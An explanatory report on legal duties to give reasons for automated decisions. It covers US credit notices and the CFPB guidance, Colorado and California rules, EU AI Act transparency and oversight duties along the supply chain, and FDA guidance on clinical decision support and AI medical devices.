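The applicant may treat the reasons as a list of things to improve, but she may still be rejected after improving them. Suppose the lender names utilisation and inquiries, and she brings both to the average for all applicants. She gains 8 and 6 points and scores 59, one point short of passing. If the lender instead names length of history and payment record, and she brings both to the level of applicants who only just passed, she gains 7 and 4 points and scores 56.

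A counterfactual explanation would describe a change that is enough for her to pass. If her points for utilisation rose from 12 to 27 and nothing else changed, she would score 60 and pass. To act on this, she would need the lender to tell her what card balance would earn 27 points. She could then pay down her cards, but she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting.

She may not be able to meet the counterfactual, because it requires 27 points for utilisation and even applicants who just pass average only 15. It also leaves out the other three factors. A lender that chose its reasons by comparing her with applicants who just passed would have to name two of those factors, length of history and payment record. Regulation B does not require a counterfactual. The lender could add one to the notice, but could not use it to replace those reasons.

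### Complex models and post-hoc explanations

Anyone with the scorecard and the averages can check the reasons in this example. Many lenders now use machine learning models that make the reasons much harder to check. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB considered whether a lender must still give specific reasons if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded that a lender must give a rejected applicant specific and accurate reasons, even if it used a complex algorithm to make the decision. It said that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, and that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving those reasons.

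Lenders can try to meet this demand with post-hoc explanations. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that these methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB did not prohibit post-hoc methods, but it also did not specify a test for whether they are accurate enough.

The CFPB provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for rejection. According to its Circular 2023-03, a lender breaks the law by ticking the closest reason if it isn't the true one. The lender must change the form or write the actual reason under "other".

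The reason must also be specific. If a model marked an applicant down for her profession, the CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believed profession and income were related. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender would probably have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

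The shopping example has a precedent in a 2008 complaint, cited in the circular, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who is told "purchases at pawn shops" rather than "purchasing history" is better able to change her habits or dispute the record. The CFPB noted that specific reasons may also expose unlawful factors.

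### What examiners found at car lenders

The CFPB also examines lenders directly. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) covers car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons when a refusal was based on a model's score. The lenders had also not validated that this process produced accurate results.

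Examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted validation reports, which examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

The evidence is limited. The CFPB uses the plural to protect lenders' anonymity, so a finding about "lenders" may concern only one. It reported that the lenders had not checked their reasons, but it did not report that any applicant had received a false one. The missing checks still matter. Even in the four-factor scorecard, changing the reference group replaced both reasons, and a lender that selects four reasons from a thousand variables has many more ways to go wrong. Applicants have almost no way to notice such errors.

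### The withdrawal of the circulars

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists them among many other guidance documents, 67 in total by the count of the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, in an article updated that month (NCLC (2025)). The CFPB gave three reasons for the mass withdrawal:

- It would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies.
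- It was cutting back its own enforcement and so had less need of guidance.
- Companies had no strong claim to rely on the documents, because guidance is generally not binding.

The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because the CFPB was still reviewing the documents. In the meantime, the agency did not intend to prioritise enforcement against companies that did not follow them.

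NCLC argues that the withdrawal of the circulars left lenders' legal duties unchanged. The ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary remained in force, and the CFPB did not criticise the content of any circular. NCLC represents consumers and has an interest in this reading, but the texts support it. The commentary contains the requirement to describe the actual factors accurately, the rule against leaving out a principal reason and the example of the car. Circular 2023-03 stated that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties.

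Lenders have more room to argue over points that only the circulars covered, such as whether they must validate post-hoc explanation methods or how to word a reason based on an applicant's profession. A lender could argue that the commentary does not require a formal validation study, but if it never tested its method, it would struggle to show that its reasons were accurate. Courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive.

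The larger practical effect is probably on enforcement. State attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission share parts of the CFPB's role, and applicants can sue. But applicants rarely have the access to a lender's model that let the CFPB's examiners find the missing tests.

### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The summary of its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists changes on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It lists no change to the duty to give reasons, and the commentary on section 1002.9 still contains the requirements described above. According to KPMG, a separate 2026 rule on small-business lending data requires compliance from 1 January 2028.

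The April rule may nevertheless make the reasons less useful to applicants. NCLC explains that under the rule, in force since 21 July 2026, the ECOA does not cover disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. Suppose an applicant learns from a notice that the lender marks down her profession, in which most workers are women. She could not rely on the unequal effect alone. She would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her sex, for example by using her profession as a stand-in for it.

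On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court over all three of the rule's changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC, which published that announcement, is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

### Colorado extends notices beyond credit

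Federal law gives a rejected job candidate or tenant no general right to the principal reasons for the decision. Colorado will require some explanation from 1 January 2027, under a law the governor signed on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 AI act. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

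The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exceptions for some sectors. It applies if an automated system "materially influences" the decision, meaning the system's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. It applies even if a person makes the final decision. If software ranks a candidate low and a recruiter rejects her partly for that reason, the employer owes her a notice.

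Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to request more information, including the system's name and the types and sources of personal data used. The applicant can have incorrect data corrected, but not predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human to review the decision, though the organisation must offer this only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

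The law requires that the person who reviews the applicant's case have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but it does not expressly entitle the applicant to the principal reasons. The reviewer may therefore know why the system ranked her low, while she knows only what kinds of data it used.

The state's attorney general could narrow this gap in rules due by 1 January 2027. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked for this in a comment on the draft of 6 October, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that a candidate who learns that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to dispute. If the candidate learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can challenge the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

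In Colorado, lenders do not have to send a second notice if their federal one also meets the state's requirements. To meet them, lenders may need to add a short statement that an automated system influenced the decision, along with instructions for using the applicant's rights under state law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so an applicant who receives no notice cannot sue under this law. The attorney general must usually first give the lender 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected.

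### California requires an account of the logic

California's regulations on automated decisions require an explanation closer to the GDPR's than to the short list of factors in a US credit notice. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed the regulations in September 2025, and businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions about people must comply from 1 January 2027. On request, a business must explain the system's logic in a way that lets the person understand how the system processed their data to produce its output. The business must also explain how it used that output to reach the decision.

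California's regulations are also closer to the GDPR in scope, because they apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a recruiter understands the ranking, studies the candidate's file and has the power to depart from the software's result. That candidate would get a notice in Colorado but no explanation under California's regulations. The regulations will also add little for many bank loans, because the privacy law behind them excludes personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

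## What must a developer tell the organisation that uses its system?

Lenders and employers often buy the software that scores applicants, so they depend on its developer for much of what they can tell applicants. From 2 December 2027 at the earliest, the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and to design each system so that the buyer can interpret its output. The Act does not clearly require developers to supply the reasons for an individual result.

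### What developers need for themselves

Developers use explanations to find errors, bias and shortcuts in their own models. A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answers in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a CV-ranking tool on one client's past hires. Most of those hires came through staff referrals, and the client saved referred CVs under file names beginning with "REF". If the model can read the file names, it may learn to rank CVs with that prefix higher. It would then do well in tests on that client's data but fail for a client that names its files differently.

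An explanation that exposes this fault can be long and technical, because its reader is a specialist with access to the model. But it has to be faithful, because a tidy chart that attributes the decision to "relevant experience" would leave the fault in place.

Post-hoc explanations have a mixed record of revealing the shortcuts a model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted shortcuts and tested whether three types of explanation revealed them. The explanations worked poorly when users didn't already know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some feature attributions also pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use it. A developer who suspects that the model relies on the file names is better off renaming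 the files and checking whether the scores change.

The best-known studies of how companies use these tools were published in 2020 and are now out of date. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most organisations that had deployed explanation tools used them to help their own engineers debug models, and few showed the explanations to the people affected. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

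Both studies came before companies began building products on large language models. The CFPB's 2025 findings on car lenders suggest that the weakness has lasted in at least some firms, because the lenders had not validated how they selected reasons from a model's score. A company that has not checked its explanations for its own use has little reliable information to give a buyer.

### Article 13: output the deployer can interpret

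The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives unexplained decisions as one reason for regulating AI, because they make it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. The Act addresses this for deployers mainly in Article 13.

That article requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions for use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows what the instructions must contain. Some items are due for every system:

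- its intended purpose
- the accuracy the deployer can expect, and known circumstances that may affect it
- known or foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
- the measures for human oversight

Other items are due only "where applicable" or "when appropriate":

- the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output
- information that helps deployers interpret the output
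- performance for specific groups of people
- information about the training and test data

Article 13 does not name or require an explanation method. If a hiring model adds up points for four factors, the provider might comply by giving recruiters the points table. With a complex model, the provider would probably need a post-hoc method, because a recruiter can learn very little from a score of 41 alone. Providers must describe a system's capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a system with no explanation function has none to describe. The general duty to make the system transparent has no such qualifier, so the provider would still have to show that recruiters can interpret the score in some other way.

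People can also disagree about what "interpret" requires. It could mean that a recruiter who sees a score of 41 need only know the scale and how often such scores are wrong, or that she must also know why this candidate got 41.

The wording of the Act gives the provider an argument for the weak reading. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86, which gives affected people their right to an explanation, is outside that section. The provider could therefore claim that it does not have to supply what an employer needs to answer a rejected candidate. The employer could reply that using a score "appropriately" includes using it in a way that lets the employer meet its own legal duties.

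### Article 14: staff who can question the output

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account, so it does not require an explanation method either. But it is stricter than Article 13 in one respect, because the provider must enable a *correct* interpretation.

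The provider must also enable staff to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A recruiter can be aware of this tendency and still accept every score. Article 14 does not require the provider to measure how often staff follow a wrong score, and it sets no acceptable rate. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, but it has no such rule for hiring or credit.

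A draft European standard on human oversight may go further. The contents page of its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on testing for automation bias, support for interpreting outputs, and training material for the people in charge of oversight.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the authorities and either the provider or the distributor. Banks meet the monitoring requirement by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

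An employer must also tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. A candidate would then know that software had scored her, but not why her score was low.

Article 26 does not require the deployer to obtain an explanation of each output or to check that the provider's explanations are faithful. An employer that follows incomplete instructions exactly may comply with Article 26 and still be unable to answer the candidate.

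### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment applies Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 to Annex III systems, which include hiring and credit tools, from 2 December 2027, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 25 for Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

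The exemption for older systems affects these duties as well as Article 86. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2029 may have no right to Article 13 instructions if the developer first sold the tool in November 2027. Developers retrain many models regularly, and the amendment does not specify whether retraining is a significant change in design.

A weaker duty already applies. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

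### Standards and guidelines

Providers can choose how to comply with Articles 13 and 14, but following harmonised standards would be safer. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirement that the standard covers.

The standards for high-risk systems are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one, on quality management. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standards on transparency and human oversight as still under development in July. The public could comment on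 the oversight draft until 7 October, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

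International standards bodies have moved faster. The Luxembourg list includes a 2025 technical specification on approaches to explainability and a 2025 standard that classifies types of transparency. Developers can use both now, but neither gives them the legal presumption.

The European Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, though these will not bind the courts. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. The Commission said in that draft that guidelines on the requirements would follow.

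### One candidate and three parties

A true explanation can become false on its way to the candidate, as a hypothetical hiring tool shows. The tool gives each applicant points for four factors, and the average applicant scores 60. The employer has decided to interview only people who score at least 50. One candidate scores 41.

The developer knows how each factor moved the candidate's score away from the average. The recruiter sees a panel in which the developer has merged two factors into "work history" to make it easier to read.

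| Factor | What the developer knows | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in employment | −16 | Part of "work history", −21 |
| Relevant experience | −5 | Part of "work history", −21 |
| Skills | +4 | +4 |
| Distance from the workplace | −2 | −2 |

The recruiter notices that the candidate has worked in the field for only eleven months and assumes this explains the −21. The employer tells her that the software marked her down for lack of experience. She can understand this explanation, and the employer believes it, but it is largely wrong. Without the deduction for experience she would have scored 46 and still missed the interview, whereas without the deduction for the gap she would have scored 57 and got one. If she took the time off to look after a child, the explanation also hides possible discrimination.

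It is uncertain whether the developer broke Article 13, because the panel is accurate but incomplete. The employer has a better argument under Article 14, because a competent recruiter using the panel misinterpreted the output.

The developer could not have written the whole explanation either, because it does not know that the employer set the cut-off at 50 or whether the recruiter had other reasons for the rejection. To give the explanation due under Article 86, the employer needs to combine its own knowledge with the developer's.

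The evidence may be gone by the time the candidate asks for it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to risks and monitoring, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A hiring tool's log could therefore record that the system scored her CV on 3 March without recording the points. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the developer hosts the tool, the employer may have no logs of its own.

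### What contracts and Article 25 can do

Article 25 deals with responsibilities along the supply chain, but it gives little help to an employer that buys a finished tool and uses it as intended. Its duties to share information run from suppliers to the provider, and from the original provider to a company that takes over its role. The employer in the example is neither a provider nor a company taking over that role, so it has to rely on Articles 13 and 14 and on its own contract. The contract could require the developer to supply:

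- the reasons for each score, with the gap and experience shown separately
- test results showing that these reasons match the model's behaviour
- a stored copy of the inputs, reasons and model version for as long as a candidate could bring a claim
- answers about individual cases within a fixed time
- permission to pass the reasons on to candidates

A large employer can negotiate such terms, but a small firm with a standard subscription usually has to accept what the developer offers. Legislators can change this by requiring buyers to give specific reasons for their decisions, so that every buyer makes the same demand of its developer. For example, US lenders must disclose the key factors behind a credit score, and credit bureaus routinely deliver those factors with the score.

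The GDPR already gives the employer some help. If the developer runs the tool for the employer, it is normally a processor, a company that handles personal data for a controller, which here is the employer. Article 28 requires their contract to oblige the developer to help the employer answer people's requests, as far as possible. This duty would matter for explanations mainly if software alone had rejected the candidate. If the employer runs the software on its own computers, the developer may not be a processor.

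Article 25 is more useful to an employer that changes the tool. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate. Under the July 2026 amendment, this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, where relevant. Trade secrets remain protected. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hires might gain the right to this cooperation, but it would also take on all the provider's duties.

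### Tools built on a general-purpose model

Many developers now build on a third company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. Suppose the hiring tool sends each CV to such a model, which returns a score. The developer no longer has a table of points, but it can delete the gap from the candidate's CV and resubmit it several times, since the model may not always return the same score. If her average score rises from 41 to 55, the gap probably mattered. But a CV contains hundreds of details, and the developer has to decide which ones to test. It could also prompt the model to explain the score, but the explanation may not describe what produced it.

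Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, with exceptions for some open-source models and a transition period for older ones. The documentation covers the model's capabilities and limits in general, but does not explain why a particular CV scored 41. If the supplier later withdraws that version of the model, the developer can no longer repeat the test.

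Article 25(4) will let the developer ask its supplier for more. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added suppliers of an "AI model" to those covered and made breaches subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The developer could use the agreement to secure notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version. The developer would still have to turn the technical access into reasons that a recruiter can use.

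The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that publishes such a model for anyone to download therefore seems to need a written agreement with every provider that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the company may not know who those providers are.

An employer may also paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a specialised tool. If the employer uses the chatbot to rank candidates, it probably turns the chatbot into a high-risk system and becomes its provider. The employer would then have to test the system's accuracy and design its oversight without being able to inspect it. The chatbot company normally has to cooperate with a new provider, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer might still be able to demand a written agreement under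 Article 25(4), which has no such exception.

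## What must clinicians and patients be told about an AI medical device?

The developer of an AI medical device mainly has to tell clinicians what the device is for, how well it performed in tests and where it may fail. Neither US nor EU device law generally gives clinicians or patients a right to the reasons for an individual result. In the United States, explanations matter more at an earlier stage, when they help determine whether software for clinicians counts as a medical device.

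### How an explanation can keep software outside device law

In December 2016 Congress excluded some *clinical decision support software*, which helps clinicians make decisions, from the legal definition of a device. The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions that the software must meet:

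- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

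Software that meets all four conditions needs no FDA review before sale. Some developers can therefore choose between explaining their software's recommendations to clinicians and submitting evidence to the FDA. Developers of software that analyses X-rays or gives treatment recommendations directly to patients don't have this choice, because their software is a device however well they explain its output.

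The exclusion is based on the assumption that clinicians will use their own judgement if they can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA does not think this holds in an emergency, when a clinician is unlikely to have time to review that basis. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on these conditions in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

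The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Neither version is binding.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
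| Software that gives one specific recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Software that gives a risk score for a disease | A device | The same policy can apply |
| Software for time-critical decisions | A device | A device |
| Description of how the software works | Summary of the "logic or methods" | Summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
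| Amount of information | No specific advice | Avoid overload and put the most relevant information first |

The change for single recommendations matters most. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when they see only one than when they see a list. The 2026 guidance still discusses automation bias but omits this argument.

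Cancer software shows how far the line between devices and software outside device law has moved. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) explained the rules for the FDA that October in *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, and one of their examples of a device was software that names a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. In 2026 the FDA gave a very similar program as an example of software that can be outside device law. It uses the same kinds of data to tell the clinician that the patient belongs to the group for which the agency has approved a particular drug. The descriptions differ, but both programs could show a clinician the same drug name.

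The new policy for single recommendations covers a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the 24-hour version fails the condition on independent review.

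Developers will presumably be the first to judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. If a developer wrongly leaves out a reasonable alternative, the clinician may not notice the omission.

### Two programs on either side of the line

The first of two examples in the FDA guidance is a program for patients with kidney failure. It reads the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in a patient's record and lists treatment options from clinical guidelines. It is not a device, because the developer tells the clinician:

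- who should use the program, and for which patients
- which data it uses, and what quality they must have
- how the developer built and tested it, and which guidelines it follows
- how this patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each option
- whether any expected data were missing

A clinician who doubts an option can look up the guideline and compare it with the record.

The other program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It reads the radiologist's written report rather than the image, so the rule on images does not exclude it. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose, its intended users and a summary of its performance. The FDA still counts it as a device, for three reasons. The clinician cannot tell which information the program takes from the record or the report. The developer does not give details, such as the mix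 of breast densities and ethnic groups in the data, that would show whether the test results apply to other patients. And the clinician cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

The missing key variables are reasons for an individual result, so this is one of the few places where the FDA's guidance calls for such reasons. If the developer supplied all the missing information, the program could apparently no longer be regulated as a device, even if it were no more accurate.

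The FDA would not normally check that information before sale. A developer using a complex model would probably identify the key variables with a post-hoc method. The guidance does not recommend any test of whether such a method is faithful. It mentions usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation but not whether the explanation is true.

### What developers disclose about regulated devices

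In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The FDA and MHRA each published them under the title *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles describe good practice and impose no duties.

Most of the information the regulators recommend concerns the device in general. Developers should describe its medical purpose, performance, risks, known biases and the groups of patients missing from its data. The regulators also see value in explaining the device's "logic", meaning how it reaches an output, but only when this is "available and easily understood".

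That qualification lets a developer leave out the reasons when the model is hard to explain. US credit law, by contrast, requires lenders to give specific reasons however complex their model is. Under the GDPR, too, complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining a solely automated decision.

The FDA gave more detailed advice in January 2025, in a draft called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It covers what developers should submit to the agency and what they should put in the labelling, which includes the instructions for users. The draft has fourteen headings for labelling. Several concern data and testing, including:

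- the sources and size of the development data, and the demographic groups in them
- the design of the validation study
- performance measures with confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each figure is
- performance by sex, age, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment
- all known limitations

None of the fourteen headings calls for the reasons for an individual result. The closest they come is to call for an explanation of what the output means and of any "metrics or visualizations" that add context to it, such as a heatmap over a scan. A developer that offers a heatmap should explain it, but the draft does not recommend that every device have one.

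Suppose that, according to its labelling, an imaging device finds 94% of lung nodules overall but only 81% on scans from one make of scanner. A radiologist who uses that scanner knows to look more carefully, but she still does not know why the software did not flag a particular shadow.

The FDA suggests, but does not require, that developers summarise this information in a *model card*, a short standard description of a model. A basic card covers the model's intended use, its intended users and the evidence that it is safe and effective. The agency provides a template and a completed example.

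The draft recommends separate material for patients only if they are among the device's intended users. Patients count as users if they operate the device, interpret its result or make decisions based on it. Someone who checks a mole with a phone app is clearly a user. A patient whose radiologist uses software to read her scan is probably not, although she could argue that she is if she has to decide whether to have surgery based on its risk estimate.

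The FDA has probably not finalized the draft yet. It put the final version on its "B-list" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and it publishes documents on that list "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2 October 2026) reported that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the new fiscal year.

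Devices built on generative AI may get their own guidance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### What clinicians receive under EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to AI devices. Its Annex I requires instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, the patient groups, the device's performance and its remaining risks, including what clinicians should tell patients about those risks. Like the FDA's draft, it does not require reasons for individual results.

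The AI Act will add to these duties from 2 August 2028. A device that needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk under Annex I if it is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Developers of high-risk devices will have to make the output interpretable (Article 13) and enable effective human oversight (Article 14). The Act's exemption for older systems may cover device models on the market by that date.

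In June 2025, EU and national authorities published guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the two laws apply together. It treats them as complementary and allows manufacturers to combine the documentation for both. The guidance is not binding, and it predates the postponement to 2028.

The clinician who uses the device has no formal role under the Act. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) examined a system under development for intensive care units in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*. When a unit is full, a coordinator has to decide which patients can move to another ward, and the system predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay. The company that develops it is the provider, and a hospital that uses it would be the deployer. The coordinator makes the decision, but the Act hardly addresses what she needs. The main rule that applies to her situation is that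 people must be able to oversee the system effectively.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the medical device regulations from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer apply to devices directly. Instead, the Commission would take the Act's requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under device law. The deployer's duties in Article 26 would apparently stop applying as well.

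The European Parliament and Council were more cautious in the July 2026 amendment, which lets the Commission limit duties only where product law gives equivalent protection. It would be hard to argue that the current instructions for use are equivalent to Article 13 as a whole, because device law has no general requirement that users be able to interpret an AI system's output.

### What a patient can still claim

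Suppose a hospital moves a patient out of intensive care after software predicts that she will soon be well enough to leave. If the system is high-risk only under Annex I, she has no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only Annex III systems. Annex III includes systems for triage in emergency care, so a patient given low priority by one could request an explanation under Article 86 once the Annex III rules apply in December 2027, even if the software is also a medical device.

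The GDPR's right to an explanation will rarely help the intensive care patient, because the coordinator makes the decision. The patient could argue that the coordinator merely approves whatever the software predicts, and could cite the *SCHUFA* judgment, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because another company drew strongly on it. It is uncertain whether courts would apply that reasoning to a hospital and its own software.

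She has a stronger claim to the data. Article 15 of the GDPR gives her access to her personal data, including her medical records. If the hospital stored the prediction, she should be able to see, for example, that the software expected her to need two more days of intensive care. She could also check whether the software used the right test results, though she would not learn how it weighed them.

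Informed-consent law, which varies by country, entitles patients to a different kind of explanation. In Germany, section 630e of the Civil Code requires whoever treats a patient to explain a procedure's risks, its prospects of success and the alternatives. A patient can therefore ask her surgeon why he recommends an operation. If he relies mainly on a software result, he may have to tell her how often such results are wrong, because this affects the operation's prospects. He would not have to explain how the software reached the result.

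Consent law also applies only when someone proposes to do something to the patient. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts the result, nobody asks the patient to consent to anything, and she may never learn that software was involved.

Some US states require clinicians to disclose that they used AI. Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, but it does not entitle patients to the reasons for the AI's result.

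### Does validation matter more than explanation?

Some researchers think regulators are right to focus on tested performance. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that post-hoc explanations cannot reassure a clinician about an individual result. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to a texture the X-ray machine produced. Clinicians tend to assume the model responded to what they would have looked for. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, and describes explanations as more useful to developers and auditors looking for faults.

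Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen reached a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They pointed out that a post-hoc method often explains a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. The clinician then learns how the simpler model works, which may not be how the complex one reached its answer. They wanted regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where appropriate.

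Medicine has precedents for this view. London observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked.

Validation can also help a clinician interpret a single result. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and negative for 90% of people without it. The share of positive results that are correct then depends on how common the disease is:

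| Per 1,000 patients | General screening | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Correct positive results | 9 | 180 |
| False positive results | 99 | 80 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 8% | 69% |

More than nine in ten positive results in general screening are false, which a doctor can learn from these figures but not from a heatmap. A doctor who knows this will treat a positive result as a reason for another test.

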